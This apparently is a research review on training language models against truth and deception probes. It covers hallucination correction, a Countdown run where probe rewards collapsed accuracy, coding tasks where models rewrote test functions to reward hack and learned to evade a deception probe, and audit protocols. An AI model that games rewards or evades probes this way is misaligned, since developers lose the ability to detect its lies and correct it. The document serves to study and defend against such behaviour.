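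To fit the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini extract about 5 million claims from 77,000 of Gemma's answers and check each claim twice. About 23% were false. When they asked Gemma to deal with the false claims, it corrected 48%, stood by 39% and retracted 13%. 15% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions. They trained the reward probes on these graded attempts. All four probes are small neural networks that use attention to weigh tokens, so they are more flexible than the linear probes in most other experiments.

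The reward also has parts that don't come from a probe. The original Gemma judges whether each attempt is illegible or vague. Illegible attempts get −0.2, vague ones get 0, and the rest get the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they get at most about two thirds as much reward, and a penalty that changes during training keeps them near 40% of the total.

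The reward probes always ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Training lasted 360 updates of 32,768 attempts each, or nearly 12 million in all.

The classification probe is the closest of the four to a truth probe, but it only selected the claims that the model had to reconsider. Its score was never part of the reward, which came from the two probes that grade corrections and retractions. The study therefore tests whether a model can learn from probe scores for these repairs. It does not test what happens when a model is rewarded for claims that a truth probe scores as true.

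### What makes up the 58%

The headline figure compares the original model on its own with the trained model plus the whole system of probes and corrections, in which the probes pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction. It has three parts:

- The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Once the system has inserted a correction into an answer, the rest of the answer contains fewer false claims. This accounts for 35 points.
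- The corrections and retractions themselves resolve some false claims, which accounts for 13 points.

Much of this doesn't depend on training, as a comparison of different versions shows.

| Model | Corrections inserted in the answer? | Fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with probe rewards, best of 32 attempts | Yes | 58% |
| Trained with probe rewards | No | 31% |
| Original model with the monitoring probes | Yes | About 31% |
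| Fine-tuned on the graded attempts | Yes | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on the graded attempts | No | 10% |

The original model gets a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so roughly half of the headline reduction comes from using the probes at run time. Prasad and colleagues report in their company's post on the study that inserted corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9 points even without training. The model seems to make more careful claims just after correcting itself.

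Reinforcement learning still did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same graded data, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run. Selecting among 256 attempts with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting with Gemma's own written verdicts. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written verdicts made the model hallucinate more.

Even the full system leaves many errors. Of every 100 false claims the trained model made, the monitoring probes caught 56. Of these, the model fixed about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. A retracted claim also stays in the answer, so the reader sees the false statement before the retraction.

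The 10 points matter most for whether training makes a model more truthful, because only they remain when nobody runs the probes. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, so they amount to a reduction of fewer than two per answer. This reduction was a side effect, since the reward covered only the attempts at repair.

The model could have achieved this by saying less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several published rewards for factuality and found that they favor length, format or brevity instead. Prasad and colleagues checked for this by counting the claims in each answer. The trained model averaged 63.4 and the original 63.6, so brevity doesn't explain the result. With corrections inserted, the count fell to 59.1, which may explain a little of the 58%. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a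 test of general knowledge.

In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model retracted a statement with the claim that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting its statements.

The same Gemini set-up labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, a weakness in the evaluation that is hard to measure. If Gemini consistently misjudges some type of correction, the probes will have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should catch common errors of this kind but could miss rare ones that the model had learned to exploit.

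### Whether the probes still worked

The reward probes picked equally successful attempts whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The monitoring probes, which do the locating and classifying, always read the trained model at run time. In answers with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision 0.85), and they flagged 56% of the false claims (recall 0.56).

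The probes' performance is far from perfect, but training doesn't seem to be the cause. Without inserted corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61 for the trained model. For the original model, they were about 0.90 and 0.62, calculated from published averages of 10.9 false claims caught out of 17.5 and 1.2 false alarms per answer. The inserted corrections make the text unlike anything the probes were fitted on, and they appear to have reduced recall more than training did.

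False alarms can make a correct answer worse, because the model earns reward only for corrections and retractions, not for keeping a true claim that the probes have flagged. The original model already tended to abandon such claims, keeping them less than 3% of the time when it chose its response by majority over 64 or more attempts.

In the company's post, Prasad and colleagues conclude from the probes' survival that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't show this, because the probes that set the reward read only the frozen copy. The results do show that nearly 12 million reinforcement learning attempts caused little accidental drift in the activations these probes read. The paper is more cautious, and says further optimisation might change the outcome.

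### What the probes saved

Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 updates with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Running their reward pipeline cost $3,818, about 90 times less. (The company's post gives a lower figure, roughly $2,500 for all 360 updates.)

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to fit the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, with one search per request, this would cost nearly $60,000. Including this cost reduces the saving from a factor of 90 to a factor of between 5 and 6. A developer could spread the cost over several training runs, but only while the probes keep working on new versions of the model.

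### A probe that predicted correct answers and ruined them

Yeung and Ramaswamy used the Countdown game, in which a player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program can check any answer exactly, so they could see at each step whether the probe's score still matched the truth. Most of their work used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

They first trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the checking program as the reward. After 100 steps, it solved 53.5% of a small test set, up from 28.6%. They fitted a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's written reasoning, just before it gave an answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct. The training made correctness easier to predict from the activations, raising the probe's AUROC from 0.912 to 0.982 (one of their tables gives 0.904 and 0.980).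 The same probe method reached an AUROC of 0.974 on a model three times the size.

They then replaced the checking program with the probe, so the reward was the probe's estimate of whether the answer would be correct. They used the program only to measure how often the answers were correct. Run A started from the model that had already learned the game, and run B from the model before reinforcement learning.

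| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: checking program | Run B: probe | Run B: checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

On problems outside the training set, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B. Both models ended up worse than the model that had received no reinforcement learning.

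In run B, the model learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of style, such as "step by step", numbered steps and words like "verified". In the model trained on the game with the checking program as its reward, 15% of responses had at least three of these features. After run B, every response did, including the wrong ones. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model first promised to analyse the problem step by step, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and doesn't equal 62. In run A, the model instead rambled through many answers, so the same probe had more than one weakness.

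The style had been only a weak sign of correctness. By the published figures, about 17% of the correct responses from the model trained with the checking program had three or more of the features, compared with 12.5% of its wrong ones. A probe that relied on style alone could not come near an AUROC of 0.98. The probe must have relied mostly on better evidence, and training exploited the small part of its score that depended on style.

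Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training made the probe's direction a partial cause of the model's answers. Before probe training, adding this direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. After run A, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with a random direction. But this test used only about 100 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the gap also arose because the random direction lowered accuracy from 24% to 17%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25%. At twice the strength, the random direction did better.

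The paper doesn't report the probe's AUROC on the models from runs A and B, or fit a new probe on them. Correctness may therefore still have been readable from these models' activations, even though the collapse shows that the probe's average score no longer indicated correctness.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A probe's AUROC measures how well it ranks the responses a model already gives. Training changes those responses, and how much this helps depends on how well the probe ranks the new ones.

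A short derivation makes this precise. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $s(y)$ be the probe's score, where higher now means more likely to be correct. With a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$, the best policy is $\pi_\eta(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. Its accuracy changes with $\eta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[c]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(s,c)$$

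Increasing the optimisation strength $\eta$ raises accuracy as long as the probe's scores correlate positively with correctness among the responses the model gives at that strength. A good AUROC before training makes this very likely at $\eta=0$, but is weak evidence that it holds at larger $\eta$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of responses are correct and score 0.9, 44% are plainly wrong and score 0.1, and 1% are wrong but polished and score 1. The probe's AUROC is 0.98. At $\eta=5$, accuracy rises to 96%. At $\eta=50$, accuracy falls to 27%, although the average score is 0.97. The polished wrong answers are too rare to lower the AUROC much, but strong optimisation favours them because they score highest.

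Choosing the best of a few responses applies much weaker pressure. In the same example, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses gives 85% accuracy, because most groups of 16 contain no polished wrong answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that using their probe to pick the best of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were correct.

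How soon accuracy falls may depend on how many flawed responses the model gives at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied training with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of responses and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. This share fell from the beginning when $q$ started at 0.5, rose and later fell when $q$ started at 0.3, and rose throughout the recorded training when $q$ started at 0.1. The two Countdown runs seem to follow a similar pattern. Run A started from the better model and held its accuracy for about 20 steps, while run B got worse almost at once.

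Ordinary reinforcement learning may lead a probe to rely on style. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features as it trained on mathematics problems. The features that grew with the reward mostly marked formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One that responded to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. If this also happened in Countdown, part of the rise in AUROC to 0.982 could come from correct solutions acquiring a recognisable style. The probe would then appear more accurate on the trained model's responses but be easier to game, because style, in the terms of strategic classification, correlates with correctness without causing it.

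The same failure can occur when a language model, rather than a probe, judges the solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which used such a judge, accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward continued to rise. Giving the judge the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

### Keeping the checking program in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried three ways of combining the probe with the checking program. In one, they multiplied the two scores. The program gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so a wrong answer can't earn more than that, whatever its probe score. In another, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and training used only the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards still set by the program. Neither version collapsed.

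| Reward | First answers correct |
|---|---|
| Checking program alone | 58.3% |
| Program multiplied by probe | 61.1% |
| Program, on the probe's top four of eight | 59.8% |

The gains over the program alone are too small to be reliable, although the selection method did halve the average number of answers the model gave per response. The remaining idea is to use the probe only to estimate how well the model is likely to do on a problem, and then reinforce responses that the program scores above this estimate. In theory, this makes training less noisy without changing what it rewards. The method was coded but not tested against ordinary training.

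They conclude that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model has to it. The phrase is a little misleading, because no gradient passed through the probe in any of their runs. The runs differed in how much reward the model could get from a high probe score without a correct answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same problem with side rewards for good habits. After about 1,300 steps, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, and changing the weights of the side rewards would have moved the problem without fixing it. The book's remedy is to give the side rewards only for correct answers. But a developer who could check every answer would have little need for a truth probe. For claims that take a lot of work to check, the result with 1% of true answers is more useful, if it holds for a probe as well as a judge.

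### Features that didn't help a robot

The third case involves a robot-control model and a different way of reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of features that become active as a robot's gripper is about to close on a bowl. It uses the features to detect failures, not to reward success.

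*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested whether such features could also guide a robot's movements. In a simulator, the model Octo-Base proposed several short sequences of movements, and the system carried out the one with the highest feature score. The features had shown some association with success in a small pilot, and the system easily found sequences that scored much higher than random ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. Octo completed all four test episodes without this selection, three of four with the researchers' own sampling method, and one of four when the system chose movements by feature score.

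This is weak evidence that optimising the features did harm. Choosing sequences at random, or by a random feature, also led to one success in four, so the harm may have come from the way the system switched between sequences. With four episodes, the gap between three successes and one could easily be chance. The study shows that a feature score can rise a lot without any visible benefit, but it involved no training, so it can't show whether training would have corrupted the features.

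*CriticHack* (2026) trained robots using learned reward models that score progress from images. In a drawer-opening task, these rewards increased both the success rate and the rate at which the robot failed by acting on the wrong object. Rewarding actual completion increased only the success rate. KL divergence from the original model was no higher with the learned rewards than with the completion reward, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Training against a truth probe could similarly make a model more accurate overall while making one type of error more common, which an overall hallucination rate would not show.

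### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | Hallucinations | Countdown | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma, 12 billion parameters | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Octo-Base |
| What the score covers | The whole correction | The reasoning before the answer | A proposed sequence of movements |
| Model that the probe or features read | Unchanged original | Copy of the model in training, refreshed each round | Unchanged original |
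| Other limits on the reward | Legibility, substance, share of retractions, KL penalty | KL penalty | None, and no training |
| Measure of success | Gemini with web search | Exact checking program | Simulated task |

The Goodfire probes may have survived because the reward in the hallucination study also required responses to be legible, specific and of the type the model had announced, whereas a Countdown response could earn nearly the full reward through style alone. The amount of training can't explain their survival, since the Goodfire model trained on far more responses than the Countdown model.

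The KL penalty was also 20 times weaker in Countdown, with a weight of 0.001 compared with 0.02. If training reached the optimum, a 0.01 advantage in probe score would multiply a response's odds by about 22,000 under the weaker penalty and by about 1.6 under the stronger one. These figures are only a rough guide because neither study trained to the optimum, and Prasad and colleagues reset the reference model partway through, which allows more drift.

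The probes also read activations at different points. The Countdown probe reads them before the model writes its answer, so two responses with the same reasoning get the same reward even if one gives the right equation and the other a wrong one. The correction probe reads the replacement claim itself, so a wrong replacement can lower the score.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model may also matter. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran their probe on a copy, but they reloaded it every round from the latest version, so changes in the trained model's activations could affect later rewards. The change in style suggests that much of the gaming came from changes in the text, which a fixed copy would not have prevented. Scoring the final responses with the original model would show how much of the gaming came from the text.

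Earning reward honestly was also easier in the hallucination study. Gemma could always retract a claim it was unsure of, and 69% of its retractions were already good before training. The Countdown model got no reward for admitting that it couldn't solve a problem, and in run A it had already gained what it could from 100 steps of ordinary training. Sounding methodical may have been much easier for it than getting better at arithmetic.

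Finally, the two results may differ somewhat less than they appear to, because an exact program would detect any gaming in Countdown, but the hallucination study would miss gaming that Gemini also failed to detect.

Researchers could test most of these explanations in Countdown by changing one thing at a time, for example by reading the probe after the answer, fixing the copy, or rewarding the model for saying it can't find a solution. The two runs with the probe as the reward cost about $185 in total, including evaluation.

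## When to train against a truth probe and when to hold it back

Training against a truth probe is safe only if undetected deception doesn't increase and the developer can still detect deception afterwards.

The first test is how many lies get past the developer's checks. Suppose a model lies in 20% of its responses and a monitor catches 80% of those lies, so 4% of responses are undetected lies. If training cuts the lying rate to 8% but the monitor then catches none of the lies, the rate of undetected lies doubles to 8%.

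The second test matters because deception can return after training, and a developer who can no longer detect it won't notice. In the harmfulness experiments, a little ordinary fine-tuning undid the effects of training with the probes.

### A penalty read from the live model

The hallucination study rewarded the model using probe scores read from a frozen copy, and the harmfulness study passed gradients through probes on the live model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) instead ran the probe on the live model and used its score in the reward, without passing gradients through the probe.

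They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The model could write its own version of the function that tests its code, and so pass without solving the problem. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a frozen deception probe, fitted on unrelated examples of deception, flagged a response. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

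In most runs, the model learned to use the loophole anyway. It first produced hacks that the probe already missed. Once hacking had become common, the model's activations also changed, so the same text got a lower deception score in the trained model than in the original, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a probe less reliable on the live model even when no gradient passes through the probe.

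A simple calculation explains part of the failure. A correct solution or a successful hack earned 3.5, a wrong solution that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Suppose the model can honestly solve a share $p$ of the problems, and the probe flags a share $t$ of hacks and a share $f$ of honest attempts. If all its code compiles, an honest attempt earns $0.5+3p-3f$ on average and a hack earns $3.5-3t$, so honesty pays better when

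$$t-f>1-p$$

The untrained model solved 20% of the problems, so the gap between the probe's true and false positive rates had to exceed 0.8 for hacking to earn less reward on average than honest attempts. On test responses from this environment, the gap was 0.41, so hacking earned more, even for a model that couldn't tell which hacks the probe would miss. A second probe, fitted on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, had a gap of about 0.87 and suppressed hacking.

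Doubling the penalty halves the gap required. But Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties also tended to move the activations further. When they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing useless responses, such as a program that returned its input.

The required gap is also smaller when the problems are easier. If the model can solve 49% of them, as it could in the easiest training set, the gap only has to exceed 0.51. Hacking was rarer on easier problems both with and without a monitor. Without one, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easiest set and in every run on the hardest.

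The calculation treats the probe's errors as random, but a model can learn which hacks a real probe misses. To see how much this matters, the researchers built artificial monitors by randomly flipping correct labels. These monitors, with 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training.

A run can pass the first test and do badly on the second, as happened with the probe fitted on earlier hacks. On new seeds, that probe suppressed hacking, but its scores for the same text drifted down by 0.32. False alarms alone can also degrade a probe. In a run with a different, very sensitive probe, the model never hacked, but the probe at first flagged about 60% of responses, all wrongly, and the activations drifted until it flagged almost none.

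Excluding flagged responses from the update, instead of penalising them, caused no drift in the activations, but some models still learned hacks that the probe missed. Even when the researchers used exact labels to exclude every successful hack, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs, because failed attempts and unnecessary ones stayed in the training data.

The test closest to a truth probe used a hallucination probe on a model trained to write biographies, with a reward that overvalued detail. The probe caught 68% of bad responses in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even the best version of the method reduced the problem only slightly. A sycophancy probe did better in a medical setting, although its AUROC was just 0.65. Sycophancy fell to the level of models trained without the loophole when the experiment used a lower threshold and easier questions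 and excluded flagged responses. All these results come from one small model trained with a weak KL penalty.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | How the score entered training | Activations read, and probe | Was good behaviour within reach? | Behaviour afterwards | Probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-detector labels, DPO | Chose preferred responses; off-policy | Original model; frozen | Yes, but a missed lie earned more | Lies in under 25% of responses at realistic detection rates, against 22% in the original model | Less useful, since truthful responses also scored higher |
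| Lie-detector labels, GRPO | Labels trained a reward model; on-policy | Original model; frozen | Yes, but a missed lie earned more | 8% lies with a 95% detector, 93% with a 57% detector | The 57% detector missed almost all lies at its old threshold |
| Toxicity, preference pairs | Chose preferred responses; off-policy | Original model; frozen | Yes | Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14–15% | Still worked |
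| Toxicity, penalty | Gradient; fixed text | Live model; frozen | No, the model had to imitate toxic text | Toxic responses rose from 22% to 35%, against 38% without the penalty | Slightly weaker, but fresh probes worked |
| Harmfulness, frozen probe | Gradient; on-policy | Live model; frozen | Yes, at no cost | Mostly still harmful | Scores shifted, but fresh probes worked |
| Harmfulness, adaptive probe | Gradient; on-policy | Live model; refitted every step | Yes, at no cost | Much less harmful, with many broken responses | Fresh probes worked |
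| Deception, adaptive probe | Gradient; on-policy | Live model; refitted every step | Yes, at no cost | Honest responses on MASK rose from 47% to 63–75% | Fresh probes worked on instructed lies, and less well on MASK both before and after |
| Correcting hallucinations | Reward; on-policy | Original model; frozen | Yes, by retracting a claim | Fewer false claims | Still worked |
| Countdown | Reward; on-policy | Copy refreshed each round; frozen | Only by solving the problem | Accuracy fell by more than half | Average score no longer indicated correctness |
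| Coding, penalty | Reward; on-policy | Live model; frozen | Only by solving a hard problem | Most runs hacked | Activations shifted near the probe's layer |
| Coding, exclusion | Removed flagged responses; on-policy | Live model; frozen | Only by solving a hard problem | Hacking continued where the probe missed it | No shift |

Behaviour clearly improved only where the model had an easy way to behave well or the detector caught nearly all lies. An easy alternative wasn't enough when gradients passed through a frozen probe on the model being trained. Running the probe on the original model instead didn't stop models from rewording their lies. These comparisons are only suggestive because the experiments also differ in model, target and length of training.

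### The dispute over holding probes back

Some researchers think developers should never train with interpretability tools, the methods for reading a model's internal workings, and should keep them for testing whether a finished model is honest. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to check. A clean result may then mean only that the model has learned to hide its dishonesty. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has proved that it teaches models to hide dishonesty.

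Nanda, who wrote the post, replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and experiments can test whether training on activations is different. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a penalty can work even if it is possible to evade, as long as evading it is harder than learning the behaviour the developer wants. In the terms used earlier, $g$ only has to exceed $b$. The results in the table broadly support this, but they also suggest that $g$ is close to zero for a gradient penalty on a frozen linear probe.

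Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training on probes, since no current lie detector seems trustworthy enough for testing. But a detector that misses too many lies for an audit is an even worse choice for a reward, because training searches for those misses far more thoroughly than an auditor does.

If training did break one tool, others might still work. Besides non-linear probes, Nanda suggests activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The evidence that other tools would still work is mixed. In the coding experiments, activations shifted at layer 22, where the probe read them, and somewhat at layer 18, but probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 showed no similar drop. When Wong and colleagues trained against a language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges they hadn't used in training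 fell by 30% to 34%. An independent check probably needs a different kind of tool.

Nanda worries most about refitting the probe frequently. A frozen probe stops penalising a model once the information moves to a new direction, but refitting lets the probe find it again, so the model must either change its behaviour or become hard to probe at all. Another commenter asked why a model that had only moved the information once would do more than move it again after a refit. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable", but conceded that it would probably make the method more effective.

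In the experiments so far, refitting the probe improved behaviour and fresh probes still worked afterwards, which is some evidence against the worry that training makes a model hard to probe. But those runs were short, and the models gave up nothing by behaving well. The toy network had no way to behave well without giving something up, and it did become hard to probe. The same may happen to other models when being honest means giving something up.

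Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination study, wants to use interpretability to control what models learn from each example. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, it agrees that a model will learn to fool a probe if the developer simply passes gradients through it. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means giving the model an acceptable way to learn from the data instead of trying to block that learning. If a developer only removes a concept's direction from the gradient, for example, the model learns to express the concept another way. To keep an independent test, the company suggests training with fast tools and auditing with slower, more powerful ones. It concedes that its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and that all these solutions need extensive testing before they are used on a leading model.

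The forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* starts from the objection that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Some participants expect the optimisation pressure to shift to parts of the model that the tools don't explain. The hallucination study can't settle this, because its reward probes read only a frozen copy of the model.

### Monitoring without reward

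A developer can also run a probe during training without including its score in the reward. The developer can then use the probe to find and fix situations in which cheating is rewarded.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. These figures may cover some behaviour that isn't plainly dishonest, because the examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. Their probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed.

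They propose pausing a run when the probe flags a hack in progress, and using the flags to find broken environments and impossible tasks. They are still studying how much this would reduce cheating. If hacking is as common as they report, pausing at every flag would interrupt training constantly. It seems more practical to rank environments by how often the probe flags them and repair the worst first.

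Training environments and benchmarks have many flaws to repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. It also cites a method of strengthening automatic checks that reduced successful attacks by Claude Opus 5 on another benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of its training environments that continued throughout a training run and led to 305 fixes in 114 code repositories. In one environment, the history of the code that the model was supposed to repair contained the correct solution.

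Using a probe as a monitor puts far less pressure on it than using it as a reward. A developer who picks the run with the fewest flags out of ten is choosing among ten models, whereas reinforcement learning in each coding run used the monitor's verdicts on about 100,000 responses. A monitor is also easier to keep up to date. *ActProbe* (2026) refitted a robot's failure detector at every training step and used it to cut short attempts that were likely to fail, while the reward still came from completing the task.

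Repair works only when the developer can find the fault. If human reviewers reward a pleasing falsehood, the fault is in their judgement, and the developer can fix it by having experts review the responses the probe flags. The experts' labels are then used in training, so the probe again influences what the model learns. This puts less pressure on the probe than a direct penalty would, but the lie-detector experiments show that it can still be enough to teach the model to evade the probe.

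### Conditions before training

A developer should hold the probe back if it is the only way to detect some type of lie, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, because training could ruin the probe and nothing else would reveal the damage. The developer should also hold it back if nobody can reliably check a sample of responses, because neither safety test is measurable without that check. These two rules are based on reasoning, not on any experiment.

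If neither applies, five conditions make training safer.

1. Honesty should pay before the probe is added. The developer should repair faulty tasks, include questions the model can answer, and reward it for admitting ignorance. The coding experiments support using easier problems. The evidence for rewarding admissions is weaker, since it comes from comparing hallucinations with Countdown, which differ in many other ways.

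2. The probe should catch enough of the model's own lies, measured separately for each type. The calculation for the coding task gives a minimum when a lie always earns full reward and a flag cancels it: $t-f$ must exceed the share of questions on which honesty earns nothing. This is a minimum because training will look for the lies that the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* recommends a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data. The scores must also differ between responses to the same prompt. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used probes to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, found that an accurate probe gave almost no training signal if it scored every task alike.

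3. The probe should read a frozen copy of the original model, unless the lies depend on something that only the trained model represents. A frozen copy makes it impossible to earn reward by changing the activations, which follows from the mathematics. The hallucination study and the drift in the coding experiments fit this, although neither compared the two kinds of reading while keeping everything else the same.

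4. The developer should begin with the weakest use of the score that might work. Choosing labels for a fixed dataset comes first, then excluding flagged responses, then a penalty in the reward. A gradient through the probe comes last. Cundy and Gleave also recommend off-policy training and strong regularisation towards a model already known to be honest. Experiments support much of this order, but no single experiment compares all four uses.

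5. The developer should set aside the means of measurement before the first update. These include labelled lies and honest responses, held-out probes at several layers, and at least one tool of a different kind. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) gives a useful model from image generation. Its researchers fixed 300 sets, each with a prompt, a good image and a bad one, before training. They scored the same sets at every checkpoint and never used them for rewards, so a drop in accuracy had to come from a change in the scorer. A second training run without the probe's score would show how much drift happens anyway.

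### Measurements during training and reasons to stop

The most important measurement is the rate of lies among responses that pass the probe, estimated from random checks. As with the random audits described earlier, the model can't avoid these checks by rewording its lies. Strategic classification theory suggests penalising the lies these checks find. The experiments with artificial monitors that made random errors give this some support, although those monitors judged every response instead of a small sample. Prasad and colleagues suggest also using expensive checks when the probe is uncertain. These can improve the reward, but they can't replace the random checks, because a model may learn to tell lies that the probe confidently scores as honest.

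At each checkpoint, the developer should also run the probe on the stored responses and compare its readings of the same new text in the original and trained models. A growing difference is a reason to stop, but it may come late. In the coding experiments, the activations drifted only after the model had learned to hack, so a developer watching only for drift would have missed the start of the problem.

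Small samples make these checks noisy. Suppose that 2% of the responses that pass are lies before training, and that the developer checks 300 at each checkpoint. If the rate doesn't change, the developer should expect about 6 lies each time. If 12 or more lies trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% at each checkpoint, and a rise to 5% triggers the alarm about 82% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. The developer should therefore pause at the first alarm, check a larger sample, and stop the run if that sample confirms the rise.

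Three other patterns justify a pause:

- The probe flags fewer responses, but the random checks find no fewer lies overall. This probably means that the probe is losing its ability to detect them.
- Responses become empty, repetitive or evasive. Some models in the harmfulness and coding experiments escaped penalties this way.
- Each refitted probe separates new lies from honest responses less well than the one before. Performative stability is no comfort here, since a useless probe can also be stable.

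After a confirmed failure, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the rise, or to the original model, and change the reward. Refitting the probe and continuing from the failed model is riskier, because that model may keep the behavior it learned in training against the old probe. This advice rests mainly on the theory of performative prediction with history and on one experiment with text reward models.

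### Auditing the trained model

The final audit starts with a random sample of responses from the kind of use the developer expects. If a share $q$ of them are undetected lies, the chance of finding none among $n$ reliably checked responses is $(1-q)^n$. For $q=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is about 4.9%. So if the developer finds no lies in 300 responses, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no lies among them. If the developer finds one lie in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

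The arithmetic assumes that the checker recognises every lie. If it recognises only half of them, a clean sample of 300 bounds the rate at about 2%. Even a valid bound of 1% allows up to 10,000 lies in a million responses, and these may be concentrated in one type of question. A model could lie every time someone asks about its own mistakes and still pass if such questions make up less than 1% of use. The developer should therefore draw a separate sample of 300 for each type of question where lying would be tempting or harmful.

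A clean audit can also miss a rise in undetected deception. The rate could go from 0.1% to 0.8% without any cases appearing in the samples from the original and trained models. To rule this out, a developer must audit both models with samples large enough to distinguish the two rates.

Random samples can miss rare lies, so the developer also needs tools that search for them, and none of these tools should have influenced training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents one candidate, a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. When AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. A tool like this might reveal deception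 that a truth probe misses, but its descriptions need checking against other evidence. The developer can then test held-out probes and fresh probes on the model's own lies to see whether deception is still readable in the activations.

An audit loses its independence if the developer keeps training until a model passes. Suppose each of ten candidate models tells undetected lies in 1% of its responses. Each has about a 5% chance of passing a check of 300 responses, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance near 5%, the developer must check about 530 responses from each model. No similar calculation works for interpretability tools, because repeated attempts can select for weaknesses that the tools share. It is safest to keep one tool unused until the last audit, and to audit again after any further training.
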